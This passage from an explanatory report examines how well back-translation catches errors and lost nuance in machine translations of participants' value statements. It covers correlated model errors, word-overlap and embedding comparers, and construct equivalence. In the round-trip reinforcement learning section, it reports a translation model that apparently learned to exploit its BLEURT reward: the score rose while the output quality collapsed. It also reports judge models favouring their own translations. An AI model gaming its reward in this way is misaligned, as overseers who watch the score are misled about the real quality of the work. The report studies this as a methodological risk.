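The first system would work well for a project that reads the forward translations, and the third would work badly. Testing more sentences of the same kind would only make the 98% figure more precise. A lenient comparer could also produce a high score. Burkert and colleagues sensibly told their judges not to penalise changes of wording that preserve the meaning, but a judge like Clef would count replacing "must" with "should" as such a change. The notes on the intended meaning may have prevented this.

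Besides reading the forward translations or planting errors, a team could test for repair with sentences that have an unexpected modal verb. If a manual says that operators "may" wear gloves where every other manual says "must", a return step that relies on convention will tend to write "must", and the comparer can then see the difference from the original.

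## What changes when one model translates both ways?

A model that translates in both directions has the same tendencies each way, so its back-translation is more likely than a different translator's to reverse the mistakes it made in the first step. A team can easily end up with this setup because, if it already pays for one translation service, it will probably use that service for both steps.

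In these constructed examples, the German comes back unchanged if one model does both steps:

| Participant writes | Project reads | A different back-translator might return |
|---|---|---|
| "Eine KI sollte Eltern nicht widersprechen" (should not contradict parents) | "An AI must not contradict parents" | "darf … nicht" (must not) |
| "Eine KI darf keine persönlichen Daten weitergeben" (must not pass on personal data) | "An AI must not pass on data" | "keine Daten" (no data at all) |
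| "Eine KI darf meine Daten nicht weitergeben" (must not pass on my data) | "An AI may not pass on my data" | "gibt … vielleicht nicht weiter" (perhaps won't pass on) |

In the first row, the model pairs "must not" with "sollte nicht" in both directions. In the second, the forward step leaves out "personal" and the return step puts it back, because people who write about passing on data usually mean personal data. In the third, "may not" can express a ban or a doubt. The model uses the phrase for bans, so it translates it back as a ban, but someone reading the English list may take it as a doubt.

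A different back-translator doesn't always help. With the ambiguous Spanish "su", for instance, almost any translator would restore the original.

### One conversation or separate requests

The riskiest way to run the check is to ask a chat model for the English and then type "now translate that back into German" in the same conversation. The German original is still part of the model's input, so the model can copy it. If it copies every time, every translation passes, whether wrong (m = 1) or right (a = 0).

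A model may not copy every time. The team can test for copying by changing a word of the English, for instance "parents" to "teachers", before asking for the German. If the German still contains "Eltern" (parents), the model is relying on the original.

Burkert and colleagues avoid this problem by back-translating in separate requests that leave out the original. But the model has the same tendencies in both directions, so any of the errors in the table can still disappear in the back-translation.

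### A simple model of the miss rate

With separate requests, a wrong translation comes back right if the return step either reverses the error by the same habit or repairs it. Let s be the share of wrong translations that the return step reverses by habit, and r the share of the rest that it repairs. If the comparer notices every difference that remains, the miss rate is

m = s + (1 − s)r

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 translations are wrong and the false alarm rate is 0.2. The values of s and r are invented:

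| Return step | s | r | Miss rate m | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46 | 6.0% |
| Different model | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145 | 2.0% |

The same model lets through about three times as many errors, although it is no more inclined to repair them.

Planted errors mainly measure r. In Oksanen's study of machinery manuals, the back-translator had not made the errors it received, so it had no particular tendency to reverse them. A team could get a reassuring result from planted errors and still miss almost half of the errors its own model makes.

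To estimate s, a bilingual reader has to find real errors in the model's forward translations. The team then translates the faulty translations back with the same model and with a different one. The difference between the two miss rates shows how much the team would gain by switching models for the back-translation.

### How independent is a second model?

A second back-translator lowers the miss rate only if it lacks the first one's habits. Let c be the share of the first model's reversible errors that the second model would reverse as well. Then s becomes cs, and

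m = cs + (1 − cs)r

With s = 0.4 and r = 0.1, the miss rate is 0.10 if the models share none of these habits (c = 0), 0.28 if they share half, and 0.46 if they share all of them. In the last case, using a second model doesn't lower the miss rate.

The best evidence on how often language models make the same mistakes comes from multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on two public leaderboards. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair had got wrong, and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer:

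| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if they guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Choosing models from different companies reduced shared errors only a little. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies, after allowing for accuracy. On HuggingFace the difference was about 7 points, and a shared architecture added nearly 8 more. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. If both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement on wrong answers on HELM was about 13 points higher. A team that picks the two best models may therefore get two that share many errors.

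Some pairs of models agreed for no apparent reason. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

The 60% covers only cases where both models err, so it isn't an estimate of c. If the second model also went wrong on half of the items the first got wrong, and made the same error in 60% of those cases, c would be 0.3 and the miss rate about 0.21. Translation also offers many more ways to go wrong than a question with three wrong answers, which should make identical errors rarer. But models trained on similar collections of translations may have learned the same mistranslations.

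Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

A project that passes a statement when most of its back-translators return the original would have the same problem as the majority vote. If it instead flags a statement when any of them returns something different, it can catch an error that all but one of the models share, but it will also get false alarms from every model.

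Models do sometimes all make the same error, but this seems to be rare. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 older models to more than 12,000 questions. On 160 questions, every model was wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others, 36 did.

### The Ladin experiments

*Rule-Based, Neural and LLM Back-Translation*, the 2024 study of Italian and Ladin, is the most direct test of changing the back-translator. It compared three translation models fine-tuned from the same base model. The models differed in the original source of their extra training data, which was a neural translation system, a rule-based one or the language model GPT-3.5.

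The researchers translated 10,000 Ladin sentences into Italian and back with every combination of the three. These are the BLEU scores of the returned Ladin:

| Model translating into Italian | Neural-data model returns | Rule-based-data model returns | GPT-3.5-data model returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-data model | 70.6 | 58.6 | 63.9 |
| Rule-based-data model | 70.8 | 80.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5-data model | 63.7 | 57.1 | 72.3 |

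Each model's output scored highest when the same model translated it back. This also held for round trips that started in Italian, although the rule-based-data model beat the next best by only 0.1 points on its own output.

The pattern can't be explained by the second model simply being weaker. The neural-data and GPT-3.5-data models were each better than the other at translating their own Italian back, so neither was weaker in both cases. When the researchers compared translations from Italian into Ladin with human ones, the three models were within 1.4 BLEU points of one another on every test set. The rule-based-data model was slightly ahead on two of the three sets, yet it was the worst at translating the other models' Italian back.

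So the models did share habits between their two directions, but those habits needn't have been errors. Where Italian has two equally good words for a Ladin one, a model may consistently choose the first and translate it back to the right Ladin word, while another model translating it back may return a synonym. In that case, the higher score comes from fewer false alarms, not from hidden mistakes. The researchers scored only the returned text in these round trips, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the higher score.

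Memorisation is another possible explanation. The 10,000 sentences were also in the training data, with translations by an earlier version of the same model. When a model was given its own Italian, it may have reproduced the Ladin sentence paired with a similar training example. A project's new statements wouldn't have this advantage unless the project had trained the model on earlier rounds.

More recent models also do well with text they have written themselves. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote test sentences in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. An automatic measure rated translations of the test sentences higher when the same model had written and translated them. Some of Gemini's and GPT-4.1's sentences degenerated into repetition.

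When one model does both steps of a round trip, it translates its own output back, and it may understand its own flawed Bemba better than any other reader would. Xu and colleagues found that such peculiarities were minimal in languages with a lot of training data, so the effect should be smaller when the intermediate text is English. It is therefore a bigger concern for questions that a project translates into Bemba than for answers it translates from Bemba.

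### Training a model to make its own text come back

Round-trip reinforcement learning trains one model to translate text into another language and back so that the returned text is closer to the original. If the model could easily achieve this through errors shared by both directions, the returned text should improve while the forward translations get worse. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (Attia and Fikri, 2026) provides a test of this prediction.

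The experiments used two sizes of NLLB-200, an open translation model for about 200 languages. Each model translated English sentences into one of six languages, including Wolof and Central Aymara, and then back into English, making several attempts at each step. The reward was the chrF++ score of the returned English, measured against the original. chrF++ is a version of chrF that also counts shared words. Training made high-scoring attempts more likely. There was no separate reward for the forward translation, and the training used no human translations.

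Attia and Fikri scored the forward translations separately by comparing them with human ones. Scores rose in all six languages for both models. The smaller model's average chrF++ score rose from 33.5 to 36.5 and the larger one's from 35.5 to 38.2. The smaller model gained most in Dyula, a West African language (18.0 to 22.5), and least in Bhojpuri (43.1 to 44.0).

This is good evidence against the most pessimistic view of shared models. A model can learn from its own round trips without inventing a private code, at least if it already knows both languages fairly well. NLLB-200 had learned from real translations before this training began, so it already matched "water" with roughly the right Wolof word.

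But the result depended on the training method. Attia and Fikri also tried an older method that trains the model directly to reproduce the original sentence after a round trip. It raised scores in most languages but lowered the smaller model's score in Bhojpuri from 43.1 to 41.6.

For Central Aymara, Attia and Fikri also tried replacing chrF++ as the reward with BLEURT, a model trained to judge how well one text conveys the meaning of another. The BLEURT score of the returned English rose while the quality of the Aymara collapsed. They attribute this to the translation model learning to exploit BLEURT. The returned English may therefore not have matched the original at all, in which case the comparer failed and the match was not produced by cancelling errors. Either way, a team watching only the match score would have seen an improvement.

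Even the successful training doesn't show that a pass became more reliable. Better forward translations mean a lower w, the share that are wrong, but training the two steps together could also increase the share of remaining errors that come back unchanged. Attia and Fikri warn that the method can reinforce systematic errors because the model learns from its own output.

Suppose that training reduces w, the share of translations that are wrong, from 20% to 15%, but raises m, the share of wrong translations that pass the check, from 0.3 to 0.6. If the false alarm rate stays at 0.2, the share of passes that are wrong rises from 8.6% to 11.7%, even though the translations are better overall. These numbers are invented, and Attia and Fikri didn't measure m.

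### When the same model is also the comparer

A team may also ask the model to decide whether the original and its own back-translation mean the same. This adds another chance to miss an error. Let k be the share of still visible errors that the comparer overlooks. The miss rate becomes

m = s + (1 − s)r + (1 − s)(1 − r)k

With k = 0.2, the miss rate rises from 0.46 to 0.57 when the same model translates back, and from 0.145 to 0.32 when a different model does. A careless comparer can therefore undo much of the benefit of using a different back-translator.

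The comparer's mistakes may also have the same cause as the translator's. A model that treats "sollte nicht" and "darf nicht" as interchangeable may confuse them when translating and then miss the difference when comparing the two German sentences. Kim and colleagues describe a similar effect when one model's answers are used as the key for marking other models' answers. The marking model accepted wrong answers that matched its own, which inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company.

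Evidence conflicts on how much models favour their own work. In Xu and colleagues' study, every model ranked its own English translations first when it both wrote the test sentences and judged the translations. Claude Opus 4 gave its own translations an average rank of 1.12, where 1 is best, while GPT-4.1 gave Claude Opus 4's translations 1.78.

Burkert and colleagues found a much smaller effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, judges rated their own model's round trips only 0.035 points higher than the other two judges did. Comparing two English sentences is easier than judging a translation from Bemba, which may explain the difference.

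The 0.035 measures how far one judge's average differs from the others', so it is reassuring about favouritism but is little help in estimating k. If all three judges accept "should" for "must", none of them will stand out. Using a separate comparer, as the Lost in Translation benchmark does, reduces favouritism, but the team still has to test the comparer on sentence pairs with known differences.

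### Is a weaker but independent back-translator better?

The main argument for using the same model in both directions is that a different one may be worse at translating. A weak back-translator will garble correct translations and raise false alarms. Using the same model raises fewer false alarms, partly because the habits that hide its errors also help it restore the original wording when its translation is correct.

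Suppose a project checks 2,000 statements, 200 of them with wrong translations. The same model has a miss rate of 0.46 and a false alarm rate of 0.1. A weaker, independent model has a miss rate of 0.145 and a false alarm rate of 0.4:

| Back-translator | Flags | Wrong translations among the flags | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 288 | 108 | 5.4% |
| Weaker, independent model | 891 | 171 | 2.6% |

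If a bilingual reader can check every flag, the independent model's flags reveal 63 more errors than the same model's, but they take 603 more checks. Checking 603 randomly chosen statements that the same model passed would find only about 32 more errors. But if the reader only has time for 288 checks, checking the same model's flags finds 108 errors, while checking a random 288 of the independent model's flags finds about 55.

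The better choice depends on how the team will use the result. A team that wants to rely on the statements that pass should prefer the independent model. A team that only wants a short list of suspicious statements for a colleague to review may do better with the same model in both directions, as long as it doesn't treat the remaining statements as verified.

For small languages, the team may not have much choice of a second model for the return translation. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash passed 97% of the texts on chains through well-resourced languages, and the next best model passed 90%. On chains that included languages such as Hausa, Amharic, Quechua and Guarani, Gemini passed 59% and the next best model 32%. Each model did every step of its chain, so these figures don't measure the return step alone, but they suggest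 that replacing the best model would reduce translation quality far more in small languages.

A team can also train a back-translator for a small language. *MAS-Bai* (2026) describes a system that translates Bai, a language of southwestern China, into Chinese, then uses a fine-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to translate the Chinese back into Bai. The system accepts a translation if the returned text scores at least 0.85 for similarity to the original. Otherwise it revises the translation up to three times, and if no version reaches 0.85, it uses the one with the highest score.

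A separately trained model like this isn't automatically independent. If both translators learned from the same Bai sentences, they may have learned the same mistakes or, like Oksanen's back-translator, learned what such texts usually say. Choosing the candidate whose back-translation best matches the original also favours wrong translations that the back-translator reverses. *MAS-Bai* describes its score as a rough signal for detecting large changes of meaning, which is a reasonable use for it.

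## Which losses of nuance does the comparison fail to see?

The comparison most easily misses flattening, where a translation keeps the main point of a statement but loses its hedging, strength, tone or connotation. A nurse who calls her patients' trust "sacred" says more than one who calls it "important", since people don't usually trade away what is sacred to them. If both words are translated as "important", the two statements become indistinguishable, although neither translation looks like a mistake.

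### Two ways for a flattened statement to pass

In some cases the back-translation is flat too, and the comparer accepts the difference. In others, the return step adds the tone that such sentences usually have, so the comparer has no difference to notice. The first three of these constructed examples need a tolerant comparer, while the last two would pass any comparer:

| Participant writes | Project reads | Back-translation | Lost from the English |
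|---|---|---|---|
| "KI sollte wohl nicht über Kredite entscheiden" (probably should not) | "AI should not decide on loans" | "KI sollte nicht über Kredite entscheiden" | The hedge "wohl" |
| "Das Vertrauen meiner Patienten ist mir heilig" (sacred) | "My patients' trust is important to me" | "… ist mir wichtig" (important) | Strength |
| "Ick finde, 'ne KI sollte nich lügen" | "I think an AI should not lie" | "Ich finde, eine KI sollte nicht lügen" | Berlin dialect |
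| "Bitte fragen Sie uns, bevor Sie unsere Daten verwenden" (please ask us) | "Ask us before you use our data" | "Bitte fragen Sie uns, bevor Sie unsere Daten verwenden" | Politeness |
| "Como enfermera, estoy convencida de que la IA ayuda" (a female nurse) | "As a nurse, I am convinced that AI helps" | "Como enfermera, estoy convencida de que la IA ayuda" | The speaker's gender |

In the fourth row, the participant made a polite request, but the project's English translation is a blunt demand. The translation back into German adds "Bitte" because Germans usually write it when they ask strangers for something. A model that rates the English for sentiment may score the participant as more hostile than she was.

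In the last row, the English word "nurse" has no gender, and the return step produces the feminine form, perhaps because it is more common for nurses. A male nurse who wrote "enfermero" might also get "enfermera" back. A strict comparer would flag his statement and pass a female nurse's, although the English dropped the gender from both.

Respectful forms can disappear in translation without the comparison showing it. A Korean participant who writes about her grandmother normally uses respectful verb forms that English doesn't have. The back-translator will probably put them back, because Korean speakers normally use them when they mention a grandmother. The two Korean texts then match, even though the English doesn't convey the respect.

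Some of these losses don't matter. If a team has already asked participants for their gender and region, it doesn't need to infer them from the grammar. But a hedge or the word "sacred" is part of the value, so the team should decide which differences matter before it chooses a comparer.

### Word overlap

BLEU counts how many words of the returned text also occur in the original, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares that match, the score is

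BLEU = 100 × b × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^(1/4)

where b is a penalty for returned texts that are shorter than the original, and otherwise 1.

Suppose a project wants participants in Germany to vote on the English statement "An AI should tell people when it is not sure", and the back-translation has "must" instead of "should". Nine of the ten words match, as do 7 of the 9 pairs of adjacent words, 5 of the 8 three-word sequences and 4 of the 7 four-word sequences. The product of these shares is 1/4, and BLEU takes its fourth root, which gives a score of 71 out of 100.

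chrF does something similar with runs of one to six letters, and in its usual form gives more weight to how much of the original reappears than to how much of the returned text is new. Here are both scores for three possible back-translations:

| Back-translation | Change in meaning | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An AI must tell people when it is not sure" | Stronger | 71 | 76 |
| "An AI should not tell people when it is not sure" | Reversed | 70 | 90 |
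| "An AI should let people know when it is unsure" | None | 0 | 57 |

The harmless rewording gets the lowest score on both measures. Its BLEU score is 0 because no run of four words matches, and it would still rank last under versions of BLEU that give some credit in such cases. The sentence with the opposite meaning gets 90 on chrF because it only adds "not" to the original.

Neither measure has a built-in threshold, so the team has to choose one, and no choice works for these three sentences. A chrF threshold of 57 or lower passes all three. A threshold of 80 flags the harmless rewording and the stronger version but passes the one with the opposite meaning.

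### Similarity of sentence embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings, u and v, is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|)

The similarity score is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. This method handles paraphrase much better than word overlap does, since "unsure" and "not sure" should get similar numbers.

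A comparison of embeddings can miss a change from "should" to "must" because one word has little influence on a sentence's embedding. As a rough illustration, suppose the embedding is the sum of ten word vectors, all equally long and unrelated to one another. If "must" replaces "should" and the two words have similarity c, the two sentences have similarity (9 + c)/10. With c = 0.7, that is 0.97. Even a completely unrelated word would leave the similarity at 0.9, or at 0.98 in a text of 50 words. In real embedding models, words affect one another's meaning, so the formula shows only why small changes can be hard to detect.

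*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about funding for Fulbright scholars, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available". Their similarity is 0.96 with SONAR, a widely used embedding model, and rises to 0.98 when one of the sentences is negated.

Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, compared the sentence "Global warming is real" with three others. They used MPNet, a popular embedding model, and a version of it that they had retrained to recognise negation:

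| Compared sentence | MPNet | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| A denial that calls it a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| A claim that the evidence is too weak | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| An emphatic agreement that it is real | 0.78 | 0.85 |

MPNet places the denial closer to the original than it places the emphatic agreement, so any similarity threshold that accepts the agreement also accepts the denial. An explanation in *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) is that researchers usually define semantic similarity mainly by topic and leave out negation. By that definition, a sentence saying that global warming is real is similar to one denying it.

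Retraining MPNet helped a great deal with negation. On a test that requires matching two contrasting queries to the right documents, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time, MPNet scored 8% and the retrained version 41%. Retraining slightly lowered the average score on 56 general tests, from 58.8 to 57.1.

For value statements, however, the retraining may make it even harder to detect a lost hedge. Truong and colleagues had a language model write negated and hedged versions of about 31,000 sentences. They then trained the embedding model to move the negated versions away from the original and the hedged versions towards it. This taught the model to treat "I will probably go to school" as a good match for "I will go to school". That helps separate "will" from "will not", but a team checking whether "probably" survived would be using a model trained to treat the word as unimportant. One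 of their tests also assigns hedged versions the highest similarity. They point out that none of their tests measures hedging separately, so it's unclear how well the retrained model distinguishes a strong hedge from a weak one.

Similar scores turn up with moral statements in several languages. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, had people and language models write the morals of stories in 14 languages. These two pairs come from models, and Wu and Piper give them in English but scored them in the original languages:

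| First moral | Second moral | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "The pursuit of truth and inner freedom requires courage." (Arabic) | "The search for truth and personal freedom may require courage." (Czech) | 0.90 |
| "It is worth seeking the truth." (Polish) | "It is necessary to seek the truth and inner strength." (Portuguese) | 0.89 |

Wu and Piper correctly present these morals as examples of related ideas, not as translations of each other. But if such a pair were an original and its back-translation, the comparison would have to detect that "requires" had become "may require", or that something worth doing had become necessary. The system for translating Bai accepts a translation at a similarity of 0.85. If its scores behave like these, it would accept both changes.

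### A language model as judge

A language model can read both sentences and rate how closely their meanings match, or list the differences. It handles "unsure" correctly, and it can in principle detect that "must" is stronger than "should". But its report depends on its instructions and on what it counts as a difference in meaning. The judge in the study of machinery manuals treated most pairs of "must" and "should" as equivalent.

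A sentence can pass even when the judge notices a difference. In the Lost in Translation benchmark, for example, the sentence with "must" would fail only if the judge called the change critical.

Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested how models judge obligations in single sentences. They added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to sentences from two collections, one about duties and one about everyday situations that don't involve obligations. The models then decided whether each sentence was "deontic", meaning that it expresses a duty. These are the average shares for which they said yes:

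| Added expression | Sentences about duties | Everyday sentences |
|---|---|---|
| "must" | 98% | 86% |
| "ought to" | 100% | 83% |
| "should" | 98% | 79% |
| "have to" | 95% | 64% |

For the sentences about duties, "must" and "should" got the same result. If a project has a model label the original and the back-translation separately and then compares the labels, it would therefore nearly always get a match, even when "must" has become "should". It could even miss a change from "must" to "must not", since GPT-4o judged 98% of the everyday sentences to be deontic both with expressions such as "must" and with negated ones such as "must not". The label is defensible because a prohibition is also a duty, but it does not record what the duty is.

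This suggests where judges that see both sentences together may go wrong, but it isn't their miss rate, because they can notice that a word has changed. Park and colleagues also asked people and GPT-4o to rate how clearly the everyday sentences expressed an obligation, from 0 to 5. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.10 without a modal expression to 4.90 with one, while people's rose only from 1.90 to 3.33, so people seem to have relied more on what the sentence was about.

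A judge that relies so heavily on modal verbs should detect when "should tell" comes back as "tells". It may be less sensitive when one modal verb replaces another. It may also raise a false alarm when the back-translation expresses the same duty without a modal verb, as in "It is an AI's job to tell people when it is not sure". The checker for machinery manuals had this kind of trouble with Finnish.

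### A human reader

A person who reads the two English sentences side by side will see that "should" has become "must", but she may not flag it, because human readers don't have a fixed threshold for what counts as an error. Brislin and his fellow reader on Guam, for example, often listed different errors.

The ratings that Park and colleagues collected suggest one reason the comparison misses some losses of nuance. People disagreed about the everyday sentences with a modal expression, with a variance of 1.84 on the five-point scale compared with 0.10 for GPT-4o. The word "must" adds nothing for a reader who thinks an AI obviously has a duty to admit uncertainty, but it makes a large difference to one who takes the statement as friendly advice.

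Modal verbs can also suggest different speakers. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who says "you have to" and an official notice that says "patrons must". The two phrases may be equally strong, but one sounds like a family and the other like an institution. A reader told to compare only meaning could reasonably pass a change from one to the other, but a project that studies how people want an AI to talk to them would lose a relevant difference.

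Human readers probably notice more kinds of flattening than any of the automatic comparers, at least if someone tells them what to look for. But they can't notice a loss that the return step has reversed. For example, a careful German reader who compares the two sentences with "Bitte" will find them identical.

### What researchers have measured

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) translated text by 14 language models from English into Japanese and back to get a plainer version of each sentence. They chose this method because earlier studies had found that translation makes text more uniform. They cite Vanmassenhove and colleagues (2019, 2021) on the loss of varied vocabulary and grammar, and Rabinovich and colleagues (2017) on the loss of an author's personal traits. Linguists call the typical features of translated text "translationese".

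The round trip made the text more conventional. In most comparisons, the returned text had fewer unusual word pairs and fewer nouns used as verbs, as in "calendar it". It also had fewer nonliving subjects paired with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "the problem bites". Relative clauses without "that" became rarer, and those with "that" became more common.

Clark and colleagues treat these as changes of style that don't affect content, which is reasonable because they wanted to know which constructions a model had chosen when a plainer one was available. But in a value statement, the same change can remove part of the message. A participant who writes that an algorithm "spits on old people" is angrier than one who writes that it "treats older people disrespectfully", and a translator that prefers common phrases may turn the first into the second.

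They didn't report testing whether the meaning survived, so their results show how much style the round trip removed but not how much content. They also looked only at the returned English, so either translation step may have caused the changes. Their text came from language models, some of which write in an unusual way. The round trip changed the text of the Llama models and of two of the three Olmo models least, and on several measures these models were also the closest to student essays. Ordinary human writing may therefore lose less than the newest models' text did.

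Related evidence comes from a study by Hart and colleagues, who compared human writing with the English that language models write when they aren't translating. The study covered several genres, including news-style narratives, fiction and personal advice. The models used "should", "have to" and "had to" less often than people did. They used "cannot" at least as often as people, and did the same with "need to" in instructions and answers to questions. The paper is inconsistent about "must", which its abstract lists among the words that models underuse and its introduction lists among those they use at least as often as people. It is a preprint and hasn't yet passed peer review.

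If models have the same preferences when they translate, a participant's everyday "have to" could turn into the more formal "need to", making the English sound less personal than the original. Hart and colleagues didn't test this. The effect should be smaller in translation because the model has a source text to follow.

Repeated translation makes small losses easier to see. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news report, translated through Thai, was about a lorry driver whose load had fallen onto the road, "writing off a passing car worth £50,000". After two round trips, the accident was only "causing damage" to a car worth "up to £50,000". After ten, the report described a bus being fined, and the driver was no longer in it.

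The first change flattens the statement, and a tolerant comparer might well accept it, but the later ones are plain errors. Mohamed and colleagues measured word overlap, similarity in meaning and the share of facts that survived, but not tone or strength, so their averages can't show how often flattening occurred. On the news articles, texts lost facts roughly four to five times as fast through Thai as through French, depending on the model. If tone is lost in the same pattern as facts, participants who write in languages that a model knows less well will also sound flatter in English.

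They also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. With almost no randomness, the texts that went through French lost a few facts in the first two round trips and then stayed stable. This suggests that a text can settle into a form that the model reproduces reliably. If a team starts its round trip from the English translation instead of the participant's own words, the text may already have lost what the model tends to drop, so a good match would be unsurprising.

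In their study of story morals, Wu and Piper tested whether translation changes what readers take from a text. Participants read summaries of novels, either in the original language or in machine translation, and wrote down the moral. If translation had removed differences between the summaries, people who read the translations should have written more similar morals. The study found no significant difference in similarity between the two groups (p = 0.213).

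This is weak evidence that nothing was lost. The standard error of the estimate was 0.021 on the similarity scale, about twice the 0.01 difference they found between morals written in the same language and morals written in different ones. They could easily have missed an effect of translation as large as the effect of language. They also measured similarity with embeddings, and one of their three models, MPNet, rates "real" and "a hoax" as close.

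In a later survey, participants chose between pairs of morals. Wu and Piper first translated every moral into another language and then into the participant's own, so that morals written in that language wouldn't have an advantage. This treats all the morals equally, but they don't measure what the extra translation removed. Participants still slightly preferred morals by people from their own language and region, so some of the difference must have survived.

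### Strict and tolerant comparers

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 translations are flattened. In 60 of these, the return step restores the lost tone, so only the other 140 show a difference in the back-translation. The numbers are invented:

| Comparer | Flattened translations flagged | Good translations flagged | Share of passes that are flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 130 | 320 | 12.7% (70 of 550) |
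| Tolerant | 30 | 40 | 18.3% (170 of 930) |
| Perfect | 140 | 0 | 7.0% (60 of 860) |

The tolerant comparer is barely better than no check, which would leave 20% flattened. The strict one does better, but 71% of its 450 flags are false alarms, and someone who reads both languages has to review every flag.

The false alarms will also affect some participants more than others. A statement in Berlin dialect will nearly always come back in standard German, so a comparer that counts matching words will flag it even if the English translation is excellent. A project that drops flagged statements to save work would first lose statements from dialect speakers and people who write in idioms.

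Even the perfect comparer, which detects every difference between the two German texts, passes 60 flattened statements because in those cases the difference is between the German and the English.

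## What can still go wrong after the wording has survived?

A correctly translated statement can still mislead a project. The value word may mean different things to different groups of speakers, so that two correctly translated statements look alike when they aren't. Or the model that sorts or summarises the statements may mishandle an accurate translation. Back-translation can't detect either problem, because neither is a translation error.

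### One word, two ideas

A question or statement has construct equivalence when it captures the same underlying idea for people in two languages. Faithful wording doesn't guarantee this. The German "Demokratie" and the Turkish "demokrasi" are both correct translations of "democracy", and all three words will come back unchanged from any number of round trips, even if Germans, Turks and Americans mean different things by them.

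The best-known example comes from the World Values Survey. In *Democracy Misunderstood*, Welzel and Kirsch (2017) ask why many people in undemocratic countries support democracy. They argue that most people there understand democracy in authoritarian ways. The 2018 journal version more cautiously describes an ambiguous understanding, in which authoritarian ideas mix with liberal ones and may even overshadow them.

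"Misunderstood" implies that the liberal meaning is the correct one. People running a project that collects values don't have to decide whether it is, but they need to know that the meanings differ. Suppose two participants write that an AI should defend democracy, but one means free elections and the other means a strong leader who keeps order. The project would record them as sharing a value. No translator could prevent this, because "democracy" is the right word in both cases.

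Such differences also exist within one language. The University of Kansas' *Understanding what democracy means proves key to supporting it, study finds* (2023) reports on research that used three waves of a survey, covering 85 countries, and found that people's knowledge of democracy is fairly low on average. Two neighbours may therefore mean different things by "democracy".

Another example is the World Values Survey question about how happy people are. "Happy" has an obvious translation in most languages, but *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research* (He and van de Vijver, 2012) cites psychological research in which North Americans tended to derive happiness from personal achievement, while East Asians tended to define it as connectedness with other people and a balance of good and bad feelings. That research did not use the survey's own data, but it suggests that a statement such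 as "AI should make people happier" may call for rather different AI systems in the two regions.

He and van de Vijver also discuss filial piety, which in most cultures includes respecting, loving and caring for one's parents. The Chinese idea also includes obedience to them and unlimited responsibility for them. If a Chinese participant writes that an AI should teach children to be "xiàoshùn", a translator may well choose "to honour their parents", which could easily be translated back as "xiàoshùn". An English reader will probably think of respect and miss the obedience. He and van de Vijver advise researchers to compare only the parts of the idea that all the cultures recognise, and to admit that this leaves the Chinese idea incomplete.

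A correct translation can also fail because the sentence doesn't fit the lives of the people answering it. The Marlowe-Crowne scale, which Brislin had translated into Chamorro on Guam, contains the item "I never make a long trip without checking the safety of my car". Jia He and Fons van de Vijver report that this item doesn't apply to most college students in developing countries. A student without a car may answer "false", and a researcher can't infer from that how flatteringly the student describes himself.

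### How researchers test whether answers are comparable

Van de Vijver and Tanzer write in *Bias and Equivalence* that every cross-cultural study has to address whether scores from different populations mean the same thing. Researchers don't agree on exactly how to define this equivalence, and Van de Vijver, Leung and colleagues (2021) cite a count of more than fifty types of definition in *Theoretical Background*. But there is a common statistical procedure for testing it, measurement invariance testing, which works on numerical answers.

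The usual model treats a person's answer to a question as

answer = a + b × v + random variation

where v is how strongly the person holds the value, b is how much the answer rises as v rises, and a is the answer to expect when v is zero. The test then goes through these steps:

1. Ask several questions about the same value in each language. With only one question, there is nothing to compare it with.
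2. Check that the same questions belong together in each language. If answers about obeying parents go with answers about caring for them in one language but not in another, the questions may not measure one shared idea. This is the test of construct equivalence.
3. Check that b is the same for each question in every language. He and van de Vijver call this measurement unit or metric equivalence.
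4. Check that a is the same too, which they call full score or scalar equivalence.

In steps 3 and 4, the researcher fits the model once with the numbers free to differ between languages and once with them forced to be equal. If the model fits the answers much worse when the numbers are equal, the test has failed at that step.

Here is why the last two steps matter, with invented numbers for one question in three languages:

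| Language | a | b | Average answer if v = 2 | Average answer if v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
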